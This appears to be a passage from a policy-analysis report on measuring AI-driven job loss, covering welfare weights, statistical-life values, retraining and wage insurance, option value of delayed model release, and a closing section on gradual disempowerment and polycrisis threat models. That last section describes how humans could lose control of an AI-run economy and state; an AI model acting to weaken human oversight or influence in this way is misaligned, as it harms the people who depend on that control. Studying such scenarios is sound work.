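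The case for net accounting is that nearly every useful machine has taken away someone's livelihood. AT&T's mechanical switches did lasting harm to many telephone operators but made calls cheaper for millions of people. A framework that counted only the operators' losses could have classed the dial telephone as a catastrophe. When the gains exceed the losses, the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off.

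Those who gain seldom compensate those who lose, and the insurer's savings don't help the examiner unless somebody pays her. It is also unclear whose gains to subtract, since the insurer's owners, its customers and the AI developer's shareholders may live in different countries from the workers. Viscusi recommended that agencies report domestic benefits whenever they report global ones, and a government assessing AI would have reason to do the same.

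Most estimates of losses from ordinary catastrophes are gross. The US government's long-running list of billion-dollar weather disasters added up insured and uninsured damage without subtracting what builders earned from the repairs. Estimates based on lost national output are closer to net, because rebuilding counts as output. This precedent only partly applies to automation, where the savings are the reason for the layoffs and exceed the laid-off examiner's loss.

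A sensible compromise is to subtract each person's gains from their own losses but not from other people's. The examiner's new salary, any compensation she receives and her own savings on cheaper insurance reduce her loss, but the insurer's profits do not. Event studies already subtract pay from new jobs, so the earnings figures come close to this standard. Unemployment benefits need care because they shift part of the loss to taxpayers without removing it. The gains to everyone else matter when a company decides whether to release the model, so subtracting them from the harm first would count them twice.

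### Giving more weight to poorer people

Even net accounting can produce a loss if the people who gain are richer than the people who lose. Freeman and Groom recommend that British officials routinely use welfare weights, which make a pound count for more when it goes to someone with less. With their recommended value of 1.25, a person's weight is:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^1.25

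A person with half the reference income gets a weight of about 2.4. If the insurer's savings all go to owners who earn $240,000, four times the examiner's old salary, and their income is the reference, her weight is 4^1.25, or 5.7. Her $15,000 loss then counts as $85,000. The owners' $50,000 gain has a weight of 1, so the yearly benefit of $35,000 becomes a loss of $35,000. If the savings go instead to customers who earn about what she did, the benefit remains $35,000. The benefit becomes a loss when the recipients earn more than about 2.6 times her old salary, or $157,000.

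If costs and benefits are weighted by income, who gets the savings matters as much as how large they are. Who gets them depends on competition among insurers. Weighting also counts the losses of low-paid call center workers more heavily, which would otherwise hardly register against a threshold in dollars. It is more controversial than discounting because someone has to choose the weights. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 allowed American agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, but OMB later withdrew the document.

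### Losses other than pay

Losing a job harms people beyond the loss of income. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same Germans over several years and found that unemployment reduced their life satisfaction by much more than the drop in income could explain. Work also gives people a routine, colleagues and a place in society.

Since 2021, the British Treasury has valued a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, at about £13,000 per person per year. If the examiner's satisfaction fell by half a point for the eight months she was out of work, the loss would be about £4,300, which is small compared with her lost pay. If it stayed half a point lower for twenty years, the present value of the loss at 3 percent would be about £97,000, comparable to what the average displaced man loses in earnings. The size of the loss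 therefore depends mostly on whether her unhappiness ends when she finds a new job.

### Putting a value on early deaths

Government analysts convert deaths into dollars with the value of a statistical life. The figure comes from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept for small increases, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

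The test case's central estimate of 3,000 to 6,000 extra deaths over twenty years comes to $43 billion to $85 billion at $14.2 million per death. Discounting lowers this total by only about a tenth, to between $38 billion and $77 billion. The deaths come about a decade after the layoffs on average, and Freeman and Groom accept that the value people place on health could grow by about 2 percent a year as incomes rise, which would offset most of a 3 percent discount rate.

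The same figure can show whether a framework's two thresholds are consistent. California's law sets a threshold of either more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, and 50 deaths are worth $710 million on this measure, which is reasonably close. OpenAI's definition is less consistent, because $200 billion is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths, while "thousands" could mean 2,000.

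Adding the value of the deaths to the lost earnings would raise the test case from $160 billion to between $198 billion and $237 billion, back to about the threshold. But it could also count some harm twice. The smaller overlap arises because the value of a statistical life already reflects what people would have enjoyed spending, so an assessor shouldn't also count the wages a worker would have earned after death. This overlap is minor because fewer than 1 percent of the 700,000 workers die early in the central estimate.

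A larger double count arises if lower pay causes the deaths. If the pay cut endangered the examiner's health, giving her $15,000 a year to make up for it would also remove the danger, so her lost earnings already include the cost of the added risk. The central estimate of deaths is based entirely on the Pennsylvania link between pay and mortality. None of the $38 billion to $77 billion belongs in the total if that link is causal, but all of it does if the shock of the layoff shortens lives and low pay merely goes with it.

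## Deciding whether the harm can be undone and how much that matters

A dollar total gives reparable and irreparable losses the same weight. Several frameworks separate the two. OpenAI counts a slow harm only if it has no feasible remedy, and the EU's Code of Practice treats difficulty of reversal as a sign of systemic risk. Whether job loss deserves the extra weight given to irreversible harm depends first on how well the known remedies work.

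### Retraining

The most reliable tests of retraining assign it at random, so that trained and untrained people do not otherwise differ. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, describes two such trials of American federal programs. He reports that participants in the first, which ran from 1987 to 1992, gained little lasting benefit. In the second, one-on-one job counseling raised employment and earnings, but training had no positive effect in the 30 months after people enrolled. That is a short follow-up for people who spend much of it in class. Federal programs also serve many people with low incomes and little work history, who face different difficulties from a claims examiner with twelve years in one job.

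Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for workers who had lost their jobs to imports. A government-commissioned evaluation in 2012 compared participants with similar unemployed workers outside the program. After four years the participants had almost caught up with the comparison group, but they had not made up the pay they missed while training. The evaluators estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, as Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. Many of these workers finished their courses during the Great Recession, which probably made the program look worse than it was.

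*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) makes a better comparison. Workers had to petition the Labor Department, where some investigators approved many more petitions than others. Petitions were assigned to investigators almost at random, so similar groups of workers got different decisions. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those who entered the program gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total. A gain of that size would make up a little over a quarter of the roughly $180,000 the examiner loses over ten years.

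By the tenth year, participants no longer earned more per year than the others. The gain faded only in states where training courses were short, and Hyman suspects that the skills they taught went out of date.

More recently, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who trained under the current federal program with similar people who got only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common of these trainees (Harvard Gazette, 2025). At the later rate, the gain would be $12,000 a year, which would close four-fifths of the examiner's $15,000 pay gap if it lasted and she got the average result.

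Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), which covers 23 million records from the same program, reports that such moves were rare and that many participants returned to their old field. It attributes much of the apparent success to wages that may have been recovering anyway. The two studies measure exposure differently; the 2026 paper uses how routine a job's tasks are. Neither could assign training at random, and people who sign up may be more determined than those who don't, so the gain of $3,000 a quarter is probably an upper estimate.

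### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new pay. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over. It covered half the gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, and did not require training. The examiner is 45, so she would not have qualified.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit as a natural experiment, comparing people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50 in a sample of 76,500 workers. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, though the difference was gone after four. Over those four years, not counting the insurance payments, they earned about $18,000 more than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. The program saved the government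 money because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

Most of the $18,000 appears to depend on a correction for other programs, chiefly disability insurance, that also become easier to enter at 50 and may draw people out of work. To remove their effect, the economists subtracted the earnings gap at 50 among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had denied. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the study, shows that gap reaching about −$14,000 after four years. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that denied workers would have behaved like approved ones, though the two groups were similar on the characteristics the economists could check. Earlier programs in Canada and Germany had modest or unclear effects, partly because few people used them.

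Even if the result is taken at face value, wage insurance would make up little of a twenty-year loss. If the examiner had been eligible, the $18,000 and the $10,000 maximum payment together would cover about 30 percent of what she loses in the first four years and about 10 percent of her $290,000 total. The insurance gets people back to work about three months sooner, but it had no measurable effect on the quality of the jobs they found, and lower pay in the new job accounts for most of the long-run loss. The benefit might also shrink at scale, because thousands of insured examiners searching at once would compete for the same vacancies.

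### Paying for a loss and restoring it

Yearly payments that closed the pay gap for all 700,000 workers in the test case would cost a government about $160 billion in present value, plus administrative costs. The examiner would have the income but not her old position, her colleagues or the chance to use what she knew. Leibenluft argues that losing a job or standing one has already attained is a harm in itself, which is one reason such programs aim both to compensate workers and to help them adjust.

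American courts make a similar distinction when deciding whether to block an action before trial. A judge will usually do so only to prevent irreparable injury, meaning harm that money awarded later could not repair. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed federal employee's temporary loss of income did not normally qualify, because she could recover the pay if she won. By that reasoning, lost wages are the standard example of reparable harm. But the reasoning applies only when someone would owe the worker that money. The examiner was dismissed legally, so unlike Murray, he has no employer to sue for lost pay.

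The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) gives a wider definition, in which a loss is irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if what can be done is not enough. The second condition covers much of what the examiner loses besides pay, but it leaves the assessor to judge what would be enough. The safest approach is to judge lost pay, lost years and status, and early deaths separately.

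### Remedies that exist and remedies that get funded

Trade Adjustment Assistance also shows that a remedy can exist in law and still reach few people. For at least six years after Congress passed it, the government approved none of the 26 applications that workers and firms filed. After Congress loosened the rules in 1974, the program covered 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81 percent to below 15 percent. Congress expanded the program in 2009 and let it lapse in 2022, so it now serves only people whose claims the government had already approved.

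The program missed most of the workers it was meant to help, even while it was running. Leibenluft compares an estimate of up to 2 million jobs lost to Chinese competition with the average of 130,000 workers a year that the program covered from 2004 to 2006. Fewer than 50,000 of those workers a year entered training. At that rate, the program would cover about a third of the 2 million in five years. If it made up a quarter of each participant's loss, as Hyman's results suggest it might over ten years, it would offset about 8 percent of the total loss.

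A better-funded program is possible. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues that training has offset little of the long-term loss because its budgets were modest. Congress can also act quickly, as it did in March 2020, when it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits within weeks of the first pandemic closures. But the pandemic was a sudden shock that hit every state at once, and the supplement ended after four months. Layoffs spread over five years and thousands of employers look much more like the trade losses.

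It is better to count lost pay as remediable only if a government will pay for the remedy, because the framework exists to predict harm, and workers in a country with no program are worse off. By this standard, most of the loss in the United States is irremediable for now, although nearly all of it would be remediable if a remedy only had to be conceivable. One awkward consequence is that an AI model is rated more dangerous whenever Congress cuts a program that helps these workers. The rating should likewise fall if a government enacts and funds a remedy.

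### What waiting is worth

Irreversible harm calls for extra caution even from someone who cares only about average outcomes. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, made this argument about the natural environment. A government that leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year, but one that clears it cannot undo the decision. If next year will bring better information about what the forest is worth, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses the option value of leaving it alone, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

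The same reasoning applies to a model that could replace claims examiners. Suppose it brings $10 billion in benefits in its first year. After that, there is a 60 percent chance that displaced workers find comparable jobs, in which case the later years bring a net benefit of $100 billion. There is a 40 percent chance that they don't, in which case the later years bring a net loss of $120 billion. A year from now, everyone will know which outcome to expect.

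| Choice | Workers find comparable jobs (60%) | They don't (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release now, with no way back | $110 billion | −$110 billion | $22 billion |
| Wait a year, then release only if workers would recover | $100 billion | $0 | $60 billion |
| Release now, and undo everything if workers don't recover | $110 billion | $10 billion | $70 billion |

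If the developer must either release the model now or never release it, releasing it is worth $22 billion more. Waiting is worth $38 billion more than releasing now, and this difference is the option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it the same way, as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments. But if the developer could undo all the later harm by withdrawing the model, releasing it now would be best, because the first year's benefits would come at no risk.

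Real cases fall in between. Withdrawing the software would stop new layoffs but would not restore the careers of examiners laid off in the first year. In this example, waiting is better if more than $25 billion of harm would remain after the withdrawal, because a 40 percent chance of losing $25 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, which equals the gain from starting early.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if it produces information. If nobody learned anything during the year, the best choice at the end of it would still be to release, and the delay would have cost $10 billion. A study that was right less than about 65 percent of the time would not justify the wait either. This is a serious problem for labor harm, because researchers learn about it mostly by watching employers use AI, and lasting losses take years to show. In the example, a trial with a tenth of the market, which risks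 a tenth of the harm, would have an expected value of about $56 billion. That is nearly as much as waiting, and the trial would be far more likely to produce information. It would only need to stay small enough and run long enough to produce meaningful results.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A general-purpose model that processes claims may also help doctors, and a patient's death during the year of waiting is as irreversible as a worker's death after a layoff. If the first year's benefits were worth more than $48 billion, releasing the model at once would be the better choice even if the release couldn't be undone. At $14.2 million per statistical life, preventing about 3,400 deaths would be enough. The OECD chapter makes the same point about climate change, where acting too early wastes money that can't be recovered and acting too late warms the planet permanently.

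Option value is also easy to overrate. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD chapter discusses, option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. An assessment of labor harm will probably depend more on whether the average displaced office worker loses 10 percent of her pay for ten years or 20 percent for twenty than on any allowance for irreversibility.

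### When everything is irreversible

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turned the economists' argument into a rule for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, much as an investor pays to keep a deal open. Whether the option is worth buying depends on its price, so the rule supports spending something on delay or monitoring, but not stopping every technology that might do permanent damage.

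The rule needs a definition of "irreversible", which is hard to write. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The examiner will never get back the eight months she spent looking for work, and a commuter will never get back an hour spent in traffic. If that sense were enough, both releasing the model and holding it back would cause irreversible losses, so irreversibility would not be a reason to prefer either.

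Sunstein defines irreversibility in two narrower ways, as the loss of flexibility, an idea from economics, and as the loss of something distinctive that has no substitute, such as an extinct species. Most lost pay fits neither well, since one dollar can replace another and a government can start compensating workers at any time. Early deaths fit the second definition. A town that empties after its main employer closes may fit both, if the people who left will not return and the place mattered to them in a way that a house elsewhere does not.

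### How fast to adopt

The choice is seldom between releasing a technology everywhere and not at all. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry decides when to switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might prove harmful. They name mass unemployment as one possible harm, along with disinformation and cyberattacks. The best plan for society is to switch an industry over once

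αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [ Qₒ ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ ÷ (ρ − gₙ) ]

- Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates gₙ and gₒ.
- α is how well the new technology suits the industry, so the left side is the extra output from switching today.
- μ is the current belief that the technology will turn out to be harmful, and λ is the rate at which the harm would show itself if so.
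- η is the chance that the industry could not switch back.
- δ is the yearly damage the new technology does once the harm appears, relative to its quality.
- ρ is the discount rate.

The bracket is the present value of what society loses by being stuck with a harmful technology. In this model, irreversibility is the only reason to wait. If every industry could always switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and each industry should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

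Each year that passes without harm makes society more confident that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman work through a case with a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, an average of 20 years for the harm to appear, and a 50 percent chance that an industry is stuck with the technology. The estimated chance that it is harmful falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without harm and 3 percent after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage.

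Those decades are illustrations, because the 20 percent is double the median answer in a survey about AI and human extinction, and nobody has estimated an equivalent figure for employment. The model is more useful for showing that a firm adopts too early if it bears only part of the damage. The insurer bears almost none of the examiner's loss. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use industry by industry, or letting low-risk industries adopt freely while the riskiest wait. For labor harm, that would mean slowing adoption where workers have the fewest alternatives. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) reports that workers in many highly exposed occupations are relatively well equipped to change jobs, so such a rule need not cover most office work.

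Two of the model's assumptions fit job loss poorly. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however few industries adopt the technology, which they say is for simplicity. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion when learning comes from use. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Gans's assumption is closer to the truth for jobs. Second, "switching back" describes industries rather than people. The insurer could turn the software off after ten years and hire examiners again, but the examiner it dismissed would by then be 55 and ten years out of practice.

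### Four questions for an assessor

Assessors can more easily judge whether a labor harm can be undone if they specify who is harmed, what would restore those people, how much that would cost, and how soon the help must arrive. Specifying who is harmed matters because a country can recover through younger workers while the displaced workers never do.

| Who bears the harm | What would restore them | Cost | By when |
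|---|---|---|---|
| The claims examiner | Pay: yearly payments. Work: a job that uses her experience | About $229,000 in present value for the pay | From the layoff until she is 65 |
| Graduates the insurer no longer hires | Another route into skilled work | Unknown | The first few years of their careers |
| Residents of a town that loses its main employer | New employers, and public services that survive until they come | Unknown, and probably large | Before younger residents leave |
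| Workers whose health the layoff endangers | Income and medical care, which can only prevent the harm | Worth up to $14.2 million per death averted | Mostly the first few years |

Harm counts as remedied to the extent that a funded program would reach the named people in time and make up their loss. The rest is irremediable or irreversible. By this test, nearly all of the examiner's lost pay in the United States is irremediable.

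How soon aid arrives can matter more than how much is spent. After NAFTA, Congress set up a loan and grant program for counties that had lost jobs to trade, but the program took more than three years to begin paying out. Trade Adjustment Assistance took seven years to approve its first petition. If extra deaths after job loss follow the Danish pattern, about half of those expected over twenty years happen in the first seven.

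## Checking whether mass job loss could lead to a wider catastrophe

Lost pay, early deaths and emptied towns are harms in themselves, and the case for calling them catastrophic depends on their size. Some writers also claim that mass job loss could cause a different catastrophe, such as the end of democratic government or a permanent loss of human control over the economy. An assessor could accept either claim and reject the other. Yearly payments to the claims examiner would replace her lost pay but would do little about a government that no longer needed her. A breakdown of government could also meet Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which the test case's lost wages do not meet.

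### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that mass job loss could lead to a wider catastrophe. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. A government that ruins its taxpayers and soldiers, for example, weakens itself. If AI did the work instead, that need would disappear, and strikes and boycotts would lose much of their force. People could then become disempowered, meaning that they could no longer command resources or influence what happens. The argument doesn't require an AI system to rebel.

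| Step | Support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most work | So far, mainly fewer entry-level hires | People may want some services from other people |
| Workers' share of income falls toward zero | Economic models | Some tasks may stay too hard or costly to automate |
| States lose their reasons to serve citizens | A comparison with oil states, and a formal model | Voting rights do not depend on having a job |
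| Attempts to correct the problem fail | Argument | Governments can redistribute income, and voters can fight back |
| The loss becomes permanent | Argument | Political systems have often reversed course |

Competition drives the first step, because an insurer that keeps its examiners while its rivals cut costs by automating may lose customers. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes automation even more attractive.

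Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only the absolute case resembles what most people mean by a catastrophe, but Kulveit and colleagues also count a permanent loss of influence as one.

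Whittlestone's version focuses on the economic steps and assumes that AI outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, businesses automate most valuable work, and people lose high-level control of the AI systems that run the economy. She considers these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable. She also proposes asking which jobs, for example in politics and infrastructure, people must keep for humanity to retain power. On that view, an electricity grid operator's job could matter more than a claims examiner's, even if both workers would suffer equally from losing their jobs.

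### When wages would collapse

Economists have modeled what happens to pay as machines approach the ability to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks that need different amounts of computing. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, while people can do all of them. Labor stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

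K/L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

- K is the amount of capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers.
- L is the amount of labor.
- Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do.

With ten units of capital per unit of labor, the limit is 10/11, or about 91 percent of tasks. Beyond that, so few tasks need a person that some people have to compete with machines, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The table applies their formulas to a case where capital stays fixed and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages and output are both set to 1 when machines do no tasks.

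| Share of tasks machines can do | Wages | Output | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 | 84% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages for a long time because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages then fall by 85 percent while machines take over just another 9 percentage points of the work. A long record of rising wages would therefore give little warning of the fall.

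In reality capital would grow, which makes labor scarcer and pushes wages up. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, the outcome depends on whether automation outpaces investment. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run. Wages keep rising if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks more slowly than that, and collapse if it shrinks faster. If the share shrinks by 1 percent a year, roughly the historical pattern, wages grow by 2 percent a year.

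If human abilities have a ceiling that machines reach, wages collapse no matter how much people invest. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three years. If a burst of automation leaves some hard tasks unautomated, wages collapse temporarily and start to recover in about the ninth year. Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse because they limit how much capital the economy can usefully add. Automating research improves the outlook by making everything more productive.

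*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Once computing can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker's pay settles at or below the cost of the computing that could replace them. If replacing the examiner took $30,000 of computing a year, she could not earn more than that for long. But total wages never fall below their pre-AI level. Workers could always form a separate economy without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market must pay them at least that much in total.

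The two results are compatible because they use different starting points. Restrepo compares the final wage with the wage in an economy that has no computing at all. Wages in the table also end at 1.0, where they began, after falling 85 percent from their peak. Today's workers are somewhere on the way up to that peak, and Korinek and Suh assume that machines already do about 61 percent of tasks. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) therefore call the benefit to workers "much less assured" when the starting point is today's partly automated economy, in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. Restrepo also accepts that his guarantee fails if the separate economy has to compete with AI for scarce resources.

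Disempowerment depends less on wages than on workers' share of income, and the models give similar results for that share. In Restrepo's model, it approaches zero as computing grows. If the world's computing could do 99 times as much work as all its people, workers would receive at most 1 percent of income, even if their pay had risen. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how this could go unnoticed. Near full automation, total labor income falls because fewer jobs remain, but pay in those jobs may not fall.

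There is evidence that workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that American workers' share of income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering the share again. This decline is hard to reconcile with the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that the share has been remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century. Even at 58 percent, however, governments and businesses depend heavily on workers, so the economy remains far from the scenario.

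### Work that people might keep

Demand for services performed by people is the main reason to doubt that workers' share of income would reach zero. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, which society may reserve for people even when machines could do them. If enough such jobs exist, wages can keep growing. For example, if people spent 30 percent of all income on services they wanted only from other people, and those services needed little equipment, workers would receive close to 30 percent of income.

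Restrepo doubts that the preference for human work would last. Someone who wants a human therapist may change their mind if a machine is much better, never tires and is always available. He thinks enough computing can make up for the missing human touch, so the cost of that computing limits even a therapist's pay. Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of sport, where people pay to watch humans struggle, which no amount of computing can produce. The disagreement is about future tastes, so current data can't settle it. It matters because if the preference lasts, the argument fails at its second step.

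Physical work could also last longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions so that tasks such as moving and handling objects need far more computing than reasoning does. If these tasks continue to need enough computing relative to the supply, people keep doing them and keep a positive share of income. Progress in robotics could eventually automate them too. An economy that needs plumbers but no claims examiners would concentrate bargaining power in a smaller group of workers.

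### Why governments might stop serving citizens

Kulveit and colleagues identify three ways in which states depend on their people. Workers pay taxes, police and soldiers can refuse orders, and human officials and judges apply the law with some discretion. AI could replace people in all these roles, and surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grow. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence would be permanent mostly because people would no longer have the means to reverse it.

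Their main evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government relies more on income such as oil revenue than on taxing its people. Such governments tend to be less accountable. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token (the unit of text that models process), uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass the tax while they still need their citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens substantial income and public services but little say in government, so they are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that exist before the money arrives may protect people, although Norway never stopped taxing its workers or needing them.

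*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models part of this argument formally. Automation lowers workers' share of income, which makes a revolt more likely. A government acting for the owners of capital can limit automation, share income with workers, or repress them. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while the cost of sharing enough income to prevent a revolt rises as wages shrink. For example, if repression costs 5 percent of output, and sharing enough income costs 2 percent today but 15 percent after most jobs have gone, the government would share income at first and switch to repression later. In the model, if the country begins as a democracy, capital owners eventually support a coup.

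The result depends on the threat of revolt. If the threat is very weak, a little redistribution keeps the peace and the government doesn't need repression. AI policing that made revolt hopeless might therefore lead to meager payments rather than violence. Governments have responded both ways. The Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their work to machines, while American authorities found ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

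A democratic government might never act for capital owners in this way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025) model how voters would use that power in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*. They find that when wealth is more concentrated than labor, a system of one person, one vote leads to less automation than the market would produce, while a system where influence follows money may lead to too much.

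Retired people are further evidence that political influence does not require a job. Most Americans over 65 do not work, yet Congress has protected their pensions and health care for decades. But the workers who pay for those programs have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. No country has tested whether elections protect people when hardly any voters work.

Redistribution would prevent poverty if governments kept it up. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource and paying everyone a share of what it earns. Kulveit and colleagues object that this makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Whittlestone likewise distinguishes giving people money from giving them power. Owning shares in AI companies would be somewhat safer than a payment that a legislature can cancel in any year, though owners still rely on courts to enforce their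 property rights. Kulveit and colleagues' objection is a good reason to design payments carefully, but it doesn't show that payments would fail.

### How voters have reacted to economic shocks

Studies of trade, unemployment and austerity provide the only direct measurements in this debate. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examined American elections from 2000 to 2016 in areas that faced more competition from China. It found "strong though not definitive evidence" that voters there had moved away from the center. Majority-white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans and majority-minority counties more likely to elect liberal Democrats, in both cases at the expense of moderate Democrats. In presidential elections, the more exposed counties shifted toward the Republican candidate.

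*The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) found that a rise of one percentage point in a European region's unemployment rate was associated with a rise of about one point in the vote for populist parties. If all 700,000 office workers in the test case stayed unemployed, the American unemployment rate would rise by about 0.4 points. By that measure, the political effect would be small, though it could decide a close election. A 10-point rise in unemployment would have a much larger effect.

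The political effect also depends on the kind of economic shock. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. After financial crises, far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30 percent, for example from 10 to 13 percent of the vote. Most of the political upheaval after these crises faded within ten years, and ordinary recessions had no comparable effect. AI layoffs during an economic boom might provoke less anger than a banking crisis, or they might provoke more if voters could see who was getting rich.

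Germany in the early 1930s is the clearest case where economic collapse helped bring about a catastrophe. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared districts by how hard spending cuts and tax rises had hit them. Where austerity was one standard deviation harsher, the Nazi vote share was 2 to 5 percentage points higher. The party's vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, so differences in austerity explain only part of its success. The United States had similar unemployment but remained a democracy. Mass job loss can therefore contribute to a political catastrophe, but whether one follows depends on other conditions.

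Automation itself has similar effects. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a review of research on the United States and Western Europe whose most consistent finding is that people who lose out to new technology turn against the existing political order. They also cite evidence linking the Swing Riots of 1830, when English farm workers destroyed machinery, to the spread of threshing machines.

These findings weaken the idea that people would lose power gradually without resisting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that speeds up disempowerment but none that slows it. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause conflict and organized resistance early, and thinks the path could branch or reverse. The voting studies support his expectation of early resistance, because people reacted while most of them still had jobs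 and influence. But they reacted partly by supporting extremists, who would not necessarily protect anyone's rights. The studies also can't show what happens when most people lose their work, since every past shock left a large majority employed.

### When several harms combine

Resistance and conflict matter more in another theory, in which job loss is one of several harms that make each other worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI causes several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to weapons, unemployment and inequality. Together, these harms do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, enough to cause an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on cases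 where things go wrong.

Job loss is relevant mainly to the second claim. Unemployment and inequality leave some people feeling shut out and produce ambitious outsiders willing to lead them, and the resulting conflict weakens the government. Wealthy people may do little about it because private hospitals and gated communities shield them from the effects. A weakened government is then less able to handle a cyberattack or an epidemic. Temporary unemployment could be enough to cause this if it came at the wrong time. Unlike gradual disempowerment, it does not require full automation or a collapse of wages.

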